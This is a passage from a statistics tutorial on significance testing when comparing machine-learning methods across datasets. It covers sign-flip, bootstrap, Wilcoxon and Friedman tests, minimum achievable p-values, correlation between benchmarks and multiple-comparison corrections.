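Wilcoxon's test counts sign patterns using ranks, but we can do the same count with the actual differences. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) explain the reasoning in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. If two systems are identical, a single system could have produced both scores on each search topic, so the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary. Swapping the labels on a topic flips the sign of its difference, and every combination of flips is equally likely.

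On the fourteen datasets, flipping the two zeros changes nothing, which leaves twelve differences and 2¹², or 4,096, sign patterns. The sizes of the twelve differences add up to 0.243, and the two losses come to 0.013, so the observed total is 0.243 − 2 × 0.013 = 0.217. Another pattern does at least as well only if its losses also come to 0.013 or less. The patterns that qualify are:

- the pattern with no losses at all (1 pattern)
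- a single loss of 0.005 (two datasets have this size), 0.006, 0.007, 0.008 or 0.009 (6 patterns)
- two losses that add up to 0.013 or less, such as 0.005 and 0.008 (8 patterns)

That makes 15 patterns out of 4,096, so the p-value is 0.0037 one-sided and 0.0073 two-sided. By coincidence, Wilcoxon's test without the zeros also gives 15 patterns, though not all the same ones.

The sign-flip test uses the average difference, as the t-test does, but replaces the t-distribution with a count of how many ways of flipping the signs of the differences give an average at least as large as the observed one. With many datasets, trying every combination of signs takes too long, so researchers flip the signs at random, for example 100,000 times, and use the share of flips that give an average at least that large. Wilcoxon's test uses ranks, which made it possible to tabulate critical values before computers.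 Smucker and colleagues argue that a researcher with a computer has no reason to use ranks when the claim is about the average.

The sign-flip test can also be used to check the t-test. R. A. Fisher introduced it for that purpose in 1935, in reply to critics of the normality assumption. If the two p-values are close, the assumption matters little. Here the p-values are 0.014 for the t-test and 0.0073 for the sign-flip test, so both results are significant at the 0.05 level, but only the sign-flip result is significant at the 0.01 level.

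### The bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the observed differences as a stand-in for all the datasets we might have tested. We draw fourteen differences at random from the fourteen, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and compute their average. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. For a test, we shift these averages to centre on zero. The two-sided p-value is the fraction of them at least as far from zero as the observed average, which is about 0.004 for Demšar's differences. The middle 95% of the unshifted averages gives a confidence interval of about 0.006 to 0.026, compared with 0.004 to 0.027 from the t-test.

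The bootstrap interval is narrower because the method underestimates the uncertainty in small samples. First, the spread of the resampled averages corresponds to a standard deviation calculated by dividing by *N* instead of *N* − 1, which makes it too small by 4% for fourteen datasets and 11% for five. Second, the simple bootstrap doesn't allow for a poorly estimated standard deviation, as the t-distribution does with its heavier tails. If the differences are normal, the shift test's false-alarm rate is roughly 15% for five datasets, 8% for fourteen and 6% for fifty, instead of 5%. A variant called BCa corrects for bias and skewness, but it still resamples the same few values.

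The table gives the two-sided p-values of all five tests on two examples. The second is from Smucker and colleagues, who compared two search systems on 50 topics from TREC, an annual evaluation of such systems. System A had the higher average precision (0.258 against 0.206) but scored higher on only 29 topics.

| Test | Fourteen datasets | Fifty search topics |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.014 | 0.015 |
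| Sign-flip | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Bootstrap, shifted | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.009 | 0.056 |
| Sign test | 0.057 | 0.32 |

The t-test, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap all use the average, and they agree closely on the 50 topics. Wilcoxon's test gives a smaller p-value than the t-test on the datasets but a much larger one on the topics.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

With *N* non-zero differences, the sign-flip test has 2ᴺ possible patterns of signs. Only one of them has the method winning on every dataset, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ᴺ for a one-sided test and 2/2ᴺ for a two-sided test. Wilcoxon's test and the sign test have the same limits.

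| Non-zero differences | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

With five or fewer datasets, none of these tests can give a significant two-sided result at the 0.05 level, however large the gains are. With six, the method must win on every dataset to reach significance.

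*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol that runs into this limit. Researchers who can do only a few training runs train the baseline and the new method with the same three random seeds and compute three differences, so the observations are seeds on one dataset. They may claim a significant improvement only if a BCa bootstrap interval lies above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. Du tried the protocol on small changes to the training of an image classifier (on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N, a version with noisy labels) and a news classifier (on AG News), measuring gains in percentage points of accuracy.

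| Dataset and size of change | Average gain | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p-value | Welch p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, small | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, medium | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, small | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
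| AG News, medium | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The protocol never declared a significant improvement, and could not have, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value with three seeds is 0.25. The test gives this value whenever the new method wins on all three seeds, however large the gains. The values of 0.24 come from flipping signs at random instead of listing all eight sign patterns. The p-value of 0.50 comes from the only comparison whose interval includes a loss.

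Du acknowledges that the test is very conservative with three seeds and presents this as a guard against overclaiming, but a rule that rejects every claim gives no information about which gains are real. Du also expects the protocol to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds. With five, however, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the protocol needs at least six.

The bootstrap half of the rule, by contrast, produces too many false positives. Every resampled average lies between the smallest and largest differences, so the interval lies above zero whenever all three seeds favour the new method. When the two methods are equally good, all three seeds favour the same one a quarter of the time.

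Du also included two comparisons with no improvement, to measure false alarms. In both, the two methods were identical and ran with the same seeds, so all the differences were zero and every p-value was 1. This confirms that the code is reproducible, but it does not measure the false-alarm rate. The two copies would need different seeds for that, as in Reimers and Gurevych's experiment.

A t-test has no such minimum. For the medium change on AG News, the average and the ends of the interval suggest gains of about 0.76, 1.13 and 1.20 points, which would give a paired *t* of about 7.5 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.017. The p-value can be this small because the test assumes the differences are normal, which three values are too few to check.

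### Demšar's case for Wilcoxon's test

To compare the tests on real results, Demšar ran seven learning algorithms on forty datasets. For each pair of algorithms, he then simulated 1,000 studies, each using ten datasets drawn at random. To imitate researchers who pick datasets that suit their method, he could raise the chance of drawing datasets that favoured one algorithm. He applied four tests to each study: a t-test on the raw differences, a t-test on relative differences, Wilcoxon's test and the sign test.

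Wilcoxon's test gave lower p-values than the t-tests and rejected the null hypothesis more often in almost every comparison. The sign test was by far the weakest. A t-test should reject more often than a rank test when its assumptions hold, so Demšar concluded that comparisons across datasets usually violate those assumptions. He recommended Wilcoxon's test unless there are many datasets or good reason to believe the differences are normally distributed.

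This experiment can't show whether the extra rejections came from more power or more false alarms. Demšar knew how the algorithms scored on his forty datasets, but not whether one was really better on all datasets of that kind. He also says that the right answer isn't well defined, because the tests measure different things.

### The objection from skewness

Urbano argues that, for search systems, many of the extra rejections are false alarms. Wilcoxon's test assumes that each rank is equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss, which is true if the differences are symmetric around zero but not if they are skewed with an average of zero. More data raises the false alarm rate, because the test becomes better at detecting the skewness.

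He calls Wilcoxon's test a test of the median difference. More exactly, its sum of positive ranks is the number of pairs of datasets whose differences add up to more than zero, including each dataset paired with itself. In the example of a method that gains one point on 90% of datasets and loses nine on the rest, both datasets in a pair show gains 81% of the time. With ten datasets, Wilcoxon's test and the t-test each show a significant gain in 35% of suites. Wilcoxon's test does so in 98% of suites with 50 datasets and in practically all suites with 100, while the t-test's rate falls to 12% and then 7%.

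Urbano measured the skewness of the differences between search systems from TREC, using 53,703 pairs of systems over 50 topics. He then simulated 100,000 samples for each combination of skewness and sample size, with a true average difference of zero. The table shows how often each test gave a false alarm at the 0.05 level.

| Skewness | Test | 5 topics | 50 topics | 500 topics | 5,000 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
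| 0.5 (median of real pairs) | t-test | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| | Wilcoxon | 0% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 (75th percentile) | t-test | 7.0% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| | Wilcoxon | 0% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 3 (99th percentile) | t-test | 13.6% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| | Wilcoxon | 0% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

The zeros for five topics arise because a two-sided test on five differences can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Symmetric heavy tails caused few problems for either test with 50 or more topics.

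An earlier study reached the same conclusion with more realistic data. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, fitted statistical models to the scores of real pairs of TREC systems, including how the two systems' scores vary together across topics. They then simulated new topics, giving both systems the same score distribution so that their true averages were equal. They computed over 500 million p-values, about half to measure false alarms and half to measure power, on samples of 25, 50 and 100 topics.

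With 50 topics, the t-test and the sign-flip test had false-alarm rates of 5%, the intended rate, and the shifted bootstrap had a rate of 5.9%. Wilcoxon's test and the sign test gave too many false alarms, and their rates rose with the number of topics. Wilcoxon's test was slightly more powerful than the t-test on some measures and slightly less on others. Urbano and colleagues recommended the t-test for claims about averages and the sign-flip test for other statistics.

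They also counted significant results that favoured the worse system. When the true gain in average precision was 0.01, the t-test on 50 topics was significant in only 9.5% of samples, and in 0.7% of samples it was significant in favour of the worse system. So about one in fourteen significant results was in the wrong direction, although the test was working correctly.

### Why another simulation reached the opposite conclusion

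Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, also simulated search systems, and recommend Wilcoxon's test and the sign test. They modelled the scores a system gives to relevant and irrelevant documents and generated ranked lists from the model. They generated two lists per query from the same model to simulate no difference, and raised the scores of the relevant documents in one list to simulate a real difference. Wilcoxon's test had a false-alarm rate near 5%, and the sign test had a lower one. Both detected real differences more often than the t-test, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap.

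Urbano suggests that the studies disagree because they simulate "no difference" in different ways. If both lists come from the same model, swapping them changes nothing, so the differences are symmetric and Wilcoxon's assumption holds exactly. Urbano and colleagues gave the two systems equal averages but did not require them to be interchangeable.

The studies therefore test different null hypotheses. Wilcoxon's test is valid if "no difference" means that the two methods are the same, but it can fail if the phrase means only that their average scores are equal. A new method is rarely the same as the baseline on every dataset, and often gains on some kinds of data and loses on others. The relevant null hypothesis for a claim that the average score is higher is that the averages are equal, so the symmetry assumption matters.

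A rejection by Wilcoxon's test is not always a mistake, though. In the example with the rare large losses, the new method does win on 90% of datasets. Demšar preferred methods that do well on as many problems as possible, and a researcher who shares that goal might welcome the result, but it would be wrong to report it as a higher average. If the claim is about how often a method wins, the sign test fits it better than Wilcoxon's, provided the suite is large enough.

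### Search topics and datasets

Urbano simulated samples of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 search topics, whereas a typical suite has about a dozen datasets. At a skewness of about 1, similar to that of Demšar's differences, the t-test's false-alarm rate was 7.0% for five topics and 5.4% for fifty, and Wilcoxon's was 0% and 9.2%. For fourteen datasets, both tests' rates are probably within a few points of 5%. At this size, Urbano's simulations are weak evidence against Wilcoxon's test, and Demšar's experiment is weak evidence for it. Parapar and colleagues found that every test missed many real differences with fewer than 30 queries, which is a bigger problem for a suite of twelve datasets.

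Differences between datasets may also be more skewed than differences between topics. TREC topics share one document collection and one measure, while a suite of datasets can mix very different tasks, and a method may fail badly on one kind of task. Fourteen differences are too few to settle this, because the skewness of samples of that size from a normal distribution varies by about 0.5 either side of zero.

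Some suites are now large enough for Urbano's objection to apply fully. *MacrOData* has three suites of 790, 856 and 800 datasets, compared with 57 in the benchmark used in most earlier work on outlier detection. Wilcoxon's test gave false alarms 45% of the time with 500 observations and a skewness of 1. *MacrOData* uses a sign-flip test on the total of the raw differences. With hundreds of datasets, this test behaves almost exactly like a t-test, because both compare the average difference with nearly the same standard error. The sign-flip test also assumes symmetric differences, but when its statistic is a total or an average, skewness has less effect as the suite grows.

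## Checking independence between datasets

All the tests on Demšar's fourteen differences assumed that the datasets were independent. Dependence between datasets is easy to confuse with dependence between the two methods' scores on the same dataset, which the paired test removes.

Datasets are positively dependent when an unusually large gain on one makes an unusually large gain on another more likely. They then carry less information than the same number of independent datasets would, and the p-value is too small. Pairing doesn't remove this dependence, and rank and resampling tests don't help either, because they also treat the differences as independent.

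### How datasets come to depend on each other

Datasets are most clearly dependent when they are versions of the same dataset. In *BT-APE*, Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) tested ways of prompting language models to classify software requirements. Two of their three datasets, PROMISE NFR and PROMISE Refined, contain the same 625 requirements with different labels. A prompt that suits the wording of those requirements is likely to help on both.

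Versions of a task in different languages can also give correlated results. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether language models can call software tools, has separate categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of 0.84 among these categories across 109 models. They also found that the leaderboard's 20 categories formed only seven groups.

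Many suites also count subtasks of one benchmark as separate datasets. MMLU, a knowledge test, has 57 subjects, but *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that two underlying dimensions explained 90% of the variance in the subject scores of 5,452 language models. Liu and colleagues' table of nine benchmarks lists ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge separately, although they are the easier and harder parts of one collection of science questions.

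Datasets with different tasks can share a source. In the BEIR suite, which Feng and Watanabe used, several tasks search the text of Wikipedia. Scores can also be linked when one trained model produces them all, because a lucky training run can raise every score. This was a minor problem for Feng and Watanabe, whose suite averages varied by at most 0.5 points between runs, compared with a gain of 2.5 points.

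Topic labels are an unreliable guide to whether datasets are independent. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings of 37 models on four benchmarks of mathematical problems with images, and found weaker correlations than the shared subject suggests. By contrast, Sha and Zhao found an average rank correlation of 0.95 between the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which range from physics to economics.

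### The correction for a common correlation

Suppose that each of the *N* differences has variance *v* and that every pair of them has correlation *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

Var(*d̄*) = (*v*/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The ordinary t-test estimates this variance as *s*²/*N*, which is too small for two reasons. It omits the covariances, and *s*² itself averages only *v*(1 − *r*), because differences that move together stay close to their own average. The true variance is therefore larger than the estimate by a factor of (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/(1 − *r*), so we have to shrink *t* by the square root of that factor:

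corrected *t* = *t* × √[(1 − *r*)/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)]

If the differences are normal and there is no true gain, the corrected *t* follows the t-distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom. For fourteen datasets and *r* = 0.2, the correction multiplies *t* by √(0.8/3.6), or 0.47. This lowers Demšar's *t* from 2.85 to 1.34 and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.007 to about 0.10.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*. The second column is the **effective number of datasets**, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), the number of independent datasets that would give an equally precise average. The last column shows how often the uncorrected two-sided test would be significant at the 0.05 level when the two methods are equally good.

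| Correlation *r* | Effective number of datasets | Corrected *t* | One-sided p-value | False alarms without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2.85 | 0.007 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 2.16 | 0.025 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.78 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.08 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 59% |

Adding datasets of the same sort doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.2, a hundred datasets are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones. Our formula amounts to adding *r*/(1 − *r*) to the 1/*N* in the squared standard error. Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping training sets adds the ratio of test-set size to training-set size in the same place.

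In a real suite, some pairs of datasets are related and most are not. The formula still works approximately if *r* is the average correlation over all pairs. Demšar's 14 datasets form 91 pairs. Seven of the datasets are medical (the two breast cancer datasets, liver disorders, lung cancer, lymphography, primary tumor and rheum), and they form 21 of those pairs. If only those 21 pairs were correlated, their average correlation would have to be about 0.44 to raise the overall average to 0.10, where the one-sided result stops being significant.

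We can't estimate a correlation common to all the datasets from the fourteen differences alone, because anything that raises all the differences together looks exactly like a real gain. The table is therefore best read as a check on how much dependence there could be before the result no longer held.

### How redundant benchmark suites are

Recent studies measure how much benchmarks overlap by comparing the scores of many models. Sha and Zhao use **effective dimensionality**. They put the scores in a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, subtract each row's average, and split the remaining variation into independent directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, the effective dimensionality is

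(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 has six benchmarks, and the scores of 4,576 language models on them have an effective dimensionality of 1.7. The value would be 6 if six directions had equal variance and 1 if a single direction carried all the variance. In seven smaller groups of models, the effective dimensionality ranged from 1.5 to 2.2. BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge) rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02.

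Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, studied 54 benchmarks for AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). They ran eight models, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), giving 16 scores per benchmark. They first picked the benchmark least correlated with the rest, then repeatedly added the one least correlated with those already chosen, judging each candidate by its highest correlation with any of them. Once they had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of the 12. They concluded that only 12 of the 54 contribute independent signal.

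The number 12 depends on the 0.7 threshold and on a small sample. Over 16 configurations, the rank correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.26, and the configurations aren't independent, because each model appears twice. Noise can also make a benchmark look distinctive, and the procedure chose two benchmarks with few tasks, starting with CodePDE, which has five, and later adding SLDBench, which has eight.

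### Correlated scores are not correlated differences

These results can't be used in the correction formula, because *r* in the formula is the correlation between the differences of two methods, while the studies measure the correlation between the scores of many models. If six benchmarks have equal variances and a common correlation *r* between scores, their effective dimensionality is 6/(1 + 5*r*²), so a value of 1.7 implies an *r* of about 0.71. Using this *r* in the formula for six datasets would wrongly divide *t* by four.

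We can write a method's score on a dataset as the sum of the dataset's easiness, the method's general ability and the method's particular strength or weakness on that dataset. Across thousands of models from weak to strong, general ability varies a great deal, which makes scores on different datasets correlate. But the gap in general ability between any two methods is the same on every dataset, so it is part of the average gain δ that the test is meant to detect. Only the particular strengths and weaknesses can make the differences between two methods' scores depend on each other across datasets. Two benchmarks whose scores have a correlation of 0.96 could therefore have unrelated differences.

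In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 robotics and spatial-reasoning benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.487 between benchmarks. When they removed the part of the scores that nine general benchmarks could predict, the average fell to 0.250, which shows how much general ability contributes to the correlation. The remaining correlation is closer to the one the test needs, but it still comes from 51 very different models rather than from pairs of similar methods.

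Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. On MMBench, a test of image understanding, Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors found much higher correlations between subtasks among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark over all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They recommend recalculating redundancy as new models appear, and warn that two tasks can correlate without testing the same ability.

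Measuring the relevant correlation would take the per-dataset differences from many comparisons, each between two methods about as similar as the pair being tested. The steps would be:

1. Subtract each comparison's average gain from its differences, so that general ability doesn't count as dependence.
2. For each pair of datasets, calculate the correlation of the remaining differences across the comparisons.
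3. Compare pairs from the same family, such as two versions of one dataset, with pairs from different families.

The subtraction in step 1 makes the average correlation slightly negative (−1/13 for fourteen independent datasets), so the relevant measure is how much higher the correlations are within families than between them. None of these studies did this, so they are good evidence that suites contain overlapping benchmarks but don't provide a value of *r* for a paired test.

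### False replication

Dependence is most severe when a researcher counts the same dataset several times. If we counted each of Demšar's fourteen differences three times and ran the t-test on all 42 values, *t* would rise from 2.85 to 5.05 and the two-sided p-value would fall from 0.014 to about 0.00001, even though the repetition adds no information. Treating each combination of dataset and random seed as an observation has nearly the same effect when the seeds barely change the results. Combinations of dataset and model, such as Liu and colleagues' 27 pairs, cause a milder form of the same problem.

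Zadenoori and colleagues developed a prompting method that automatically rewrites a prompt and keeps the best version. They tested it on three datasets with five language models each, and ran Wilcoxon tests on the 15 results as if they were independent. The method beat all four standard prompting strategies, with corrected p-values of 0.002 or less.

The strongest of the four strategies shows the model examples with worked reasoning. The published summary reports a gain of 0.114 over this strategy on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gain averages only 0.075 across the 15 cells in the paper's results tables. The table below gives the results of paired t-tests on those 15 differences, with different choices of what counts as one observation.

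| One observation | Number | *t* | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset with each language model | 15 | 4.53 | 0.0005 |
| A language model, averaged over datasets | 5 | 3.60 | 0.023 |
| A dataset, averaged over language models | 3 | 13.7 | 0.005 |
| A source of data (PROMISE or SecReq) | 2 | 10.5 | 0.06 |

The gain varied more between language models (from 0.023 for Granite to 0.147 for Ministral) than between datasets (averages of 0.074, 0.084 and 0.065). The test on five language models supports a claim about similar models on these three datasets. The dataset averages happen to be very close, which makes *t* very large in a test across datasets, but three datasets are too few to show that gains on new datasets would be as similar. Combining the two PROMISE datasets leaves only two independent sources, which is hardly enough for any claim about requirements in general.

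Zadenoori and colleagues did allow for dependence in another part of the study, which asked what features good prompts have in common. Their 287 prompts came from 15 searches, and each prompt was a revision of an earlier one, so they used a mixed model with a separate baseline for each search. In this model, the prompt features explained 21% of the variance in performance, compared with 76% when they pooled all the prompts. A similar model for the main comparison would include separate effects for datasets and for language models, although three datasets would be too few to estimate the variation between datasets well.

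Test items can also form clusters, for example when several questions refer to one passage. Treating clustered items as independent overstates the evidence, as does combining p-values from related datasets.

### Working with families of datasets

The remedies all begin by grouping datasets that share a source, test items or a task format. The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the results, because different groupings can lead to different conclusions.

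We average the differences within each family and run the paired test on the averages, so *N* becomes the number of families. In Demšar's example, the seven medical datasets become one value of 0.021, which leaves eight values. The average gain falls from 0.0155 to 0.0113, *t* falls from 2.85 to 2.51 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.007 to 0.020. The average gain also changes meaning, because each of the other seven datasets now has as much weight as the whole medical family.

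Dependence between datasets can affect a ranking even without a significance test. Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of two pairs of closely related benchmarks with its average, which reduced their suite from 12 columns to 10. Of their 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. They don't present the new ranking as correct, because merging benchmarks is itself a choice.

We can keep the ordinary average over datasets and calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole families of datasets. Feng and Watanabe's comparison of the dot product with cosine similarity is a good example, because BEIR classifies its datasets by type of task.

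| Type of task | Datasets | Total gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NQ, HotpotQA, FiQA | +15.02 | +5.01 |
| Fact checking | FEVER, Climate-FEVER, SciFact | +12.57 | +4.19 |
| Finding duplicate questions | CQADupStack, Quora | +6.28 | +3.14 |
| Entity search | DBPedia | +4.08 | +4.08 |
| Biomedical search | TREC-COVID, NFCorpus | +2.96 | +1.48 |
| Citation prediction | SCIDOCS | +0.72 | +0.72 |
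| Argument search | ArguAna, Touché-2020 | −6.38 | −3.19 |

The dot product lost on both argument-search datasets, which suggests that they aren't independent evidence. The family version of the sign-flip test flips the signs of all the gains in a family together. With seven families there are 2⁷, or 128, sign patterns, and in eight of them the total gain is at least as large as the observed 35.25, so the two-sided p-value is 16/128, or 0.125. Flipping the fourteen datasets separately gives 0.028. For a bootstrap interval, we would draw seven families with replacement and include all the datasets in each family drawn, but with so few families the interval would be too narrow.

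The family-level test allows for any amount of correlation within a family but has lower power. The sign-flip test now requires at least six families, rather than six datasets, for a significant two-sided result.

We can also repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, though this only checks whether the result depends on one kind of data. The dot product's average gain stays between 1.8 and 3.5 points whichever family we leave out. But the two-sided p-value of the t-test rises from 0.029 to 0.12 without the question-answering datasets, and falls to 0.003 without the argument-search ones. In Demšar's example, the seven non-medical datasets have an average gain of 0.010 and a one-sided p-value of 0.046.

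When the datasets fall into several families, we can estimate the correlation within families by analysis of variance, which compares the spread between family averages with the spread inside families. On the BEIR differences, this gives a correlation of about 0.13. Only nine of the 91 pairs of datasets belong to the same family, so the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.013 and the effective number of datasets is 12. The corrected *t* is 2.26, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.04.

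That estimate is very uncertain because seven families are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from zero or from a much larger one. The p-value of 0.04 is therefore less secure than the 0.125 from the family-level test. The estimate also assumes that different families are independent. A researcher could report fourteen datasets in seven families, equivalent to about 12 independent datasets, with p-values of 0.03 for separate datasets and 0.125 for whole families.

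## Comparing more than two methods

Besides C4.5 and C4.5+m, Demšar tested C4.5+cf, which tunes a setting that controls how heavily the program prunes its trees, and C4.5+m+cf, which tunes both settings. Four methods form six pairs. We could run a paired test on each pair, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Demšar's example of bad practice is a paper that compares seven algorithms with all 21 possible paired t-tests and then lists the significant ones. If all seven algorithms are equally good, 21 tests at the 0.05 level produce about one false alarm on average. The **family-wise error** is the probability of at least one false alarm in the set of tests. For 21 independent tests it would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. These tests are not independent, because each algorithm appears in six of them. For normal scores on many datasets, the family-wise error is about 44% with seven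 algorithms and about 20% with four, which need six tests.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 21 tests must reach 0.05/21, or 0.0024. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is true whether or not the tests are independent, although Demšar repeats a remark that the correction assumes independent hypotheses. The main drawback is lower power. With fourteen datasets, a paired *t* would have to exceed about 3.8 instead of 2.16, and C4.5+m reached only 2.85.

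### One test for all the methods

Another approach begins with a single test of whether the methods differ at all. The standard test is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which splits the variation in the scores into differences between methods, differences between datasets and a remainder. It rejects the null hypothesis if the variation between methods is large compared with the remainder. For the four versions of C4.5, it gives an *F* of 4.45 and a p-value of about 0.009.

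ANOVA assumes normal data and sphericity, which means that the variance of the differences between two methods is the same for every pair. Demšar considered the sphericity assumption the more serious problem. In his data, the variance of the differences between C4.5 and C4.5+cf is 0.00103, three times the 0.00034 between C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf. A follow-up test that uses one pooled variance for every pair would therefore be too strict for some pairs and too lenient for others.

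He recommended the **Friedman test**, which uses only ranks. On each dataset the best method gets rank 1 and the worst rank 4, and tied methods share the average of their ranks. The AUCs of C4.5 and C4.5+m are the same as before, so the table gives only those of the two new versions, followed by the ranks of all four methods.

| Dataset | AUC, C4.5+cf | AUC, C4.5+m+cf | Rank, C4.5 | Rank, C4.5+m | Rank, C4.5+cf | Rank, C4.5+m+cf |
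|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.771 | 0.798 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.590 | 0.569 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.968 | 0.967 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cmc | 0.654 | 0.657 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | 0.886 | 0.898 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iris | 0.916 | 0.931 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.609 | 0.685 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.563 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
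| Lymphography | 0.866 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Primary tumor | 0.965 | 0.962 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheum | 0.614 | 0.669 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 0.975 | 0.975 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 0.946 | 0.970 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average rank** | | | **3.143** | **2.000** | **2.893** | **1.964** |

If the four methods were equivalent, each would have an average rank near 2.5. For *k* methods with average ranks *R*ⱼ, the Friedman statistic measures how far the ranks are from that:

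χ² = 12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) × [Σ*R*ⱼ² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

Here 12 × 14/20 is 8.4, the squared average ranks add up to 26.10, and *k*(*k* + 1)²/4 is 25, so χ² is 9.28. A chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.026. Software that adjusts for ties gives a statistic of 10.2.

Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that this statistic is too conservative and proposed a better one:

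*F* = (*N* − 1)χ² / (*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²) = 13 × 9.28 / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69

With 3 and 39 degrees of freedom, the critical value at the 0.05 level is 2.85. We can therefore reject the hypothesis that the four versions are equivalent, but the test doesn't show which of them differ.

### The Nemenyi test and the critical-difference diagram

To find out which methods differ, Demšar used the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the **critical difference**:

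CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*))

The multiplier *q* grows with the number of methods to account for the number of pairs compared. For four methods at the 0.05 level it is 2.569, so the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488, or 1.25. The largest gap in the table, between C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf, is 1.18. The Nemenyi test therefore finds no significant difference between any two methods, although the Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all four are equivalent. Demšar attributes such contradictions to the lower power of the follow-up test, and the only safe conclusion is that some of the methods differ.

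At the 0.10 level the critical difference falls to 1.12, and C4.5 is then significantly worse than C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf. Demšar proposed a now-common diagram for showing such results. It places each method on a horizontal axis at its average rank, with the best on the right, and a thick bar joins methods whose ranks are within one critical difference. At the 0.10 level, one bar runs from C4.5+m+cf through C4.5+m to C4.5+cf, and another joins C4.5+cf to C4.5.

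The bars overlap at C4.5+cf because the data are insufficient to place it in one group. Demšar calls the claim that it belongs to both "statistical nonsense", because one method can't come from two different populations. A bar means only that the test failed to separate the methods, not that they are equally good. With few datasets, the bars will be long whether or not the methods differ. Distances along the axis are differences in rank, so they don't show the size of the gains.

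### Comparing several methods with one baseline

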